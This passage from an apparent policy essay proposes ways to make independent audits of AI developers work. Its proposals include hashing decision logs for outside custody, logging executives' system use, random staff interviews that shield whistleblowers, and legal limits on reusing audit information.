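Middle managers may resist oversight more than other staff or executives. They approve many of the decisions an evaluator would question, but they have less influence than executives over the terms of the oversight and less protection if something goes wrong. No study of AI developers has tested this.

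### Designs that would help

Independent custody would make it harder for executives to change a record after the fact, and the custodian would not need to hold the company's secrets. Each day, the company could run its decision log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and send only the code to an outside body. If anyone later altered a single word, the log would no longer produce the same code.

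A hash cannot reveal a decision that nobody wrote down. To find such decisions, evaluators could start from things the company cannot hide from them, such as every model it has released or put into internal use, and ask for the written approval of each. They could also start from the most serious incidents of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, those incidents. Evaluators should check every major safety decision, because a company may make only 20 a year and a random sample of a few would easily miss one without a record.

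AI developers should log executives' use of shared systems just as they log everyone else's, and someone who does not report to those executives should review the entries. This would not capture private conversations, but it would remove the exemption that staff at Meta suspected their leaders had. It would also give executives a personal reason to care whether the security team handles logs fairly.

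Reporting to evaluators is only safe if the company cannot work out who did it. Employee-like access makes it harder to keep reporters anonymous, since calendars, door records and chat logs may show who met the evaluators. Evaluators could make volunteers harder to identify by routinely interviewing employees at random. If they speak to 30 randomly chosen employees a month and two others come forward, a manager who sees all 32 names has only a 6% chance of picking a volunteer by guessing. Fifteen interviews in 11 weeks would give much less cover, particularly if the evaluators chose people for what they knew.

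Limits on how audit information can be reused would help staff and executives speak frankly. Evaluators could read an engineer's log to test whether the company's monitoring works, without telling her manager what she wrote. An executive could admit a mistake without being disciplined, but deliberate breaches of the safety rules would not be protected, as in the agreements on flight data. A contract between a company and its evaluators could not guarantee all of this, because a court can order either to hand over documents. American airlines and pilots wanted their protection from the regulator written into regulations, and people at AI developers would probably also need a law before they trusted a promise of protection.
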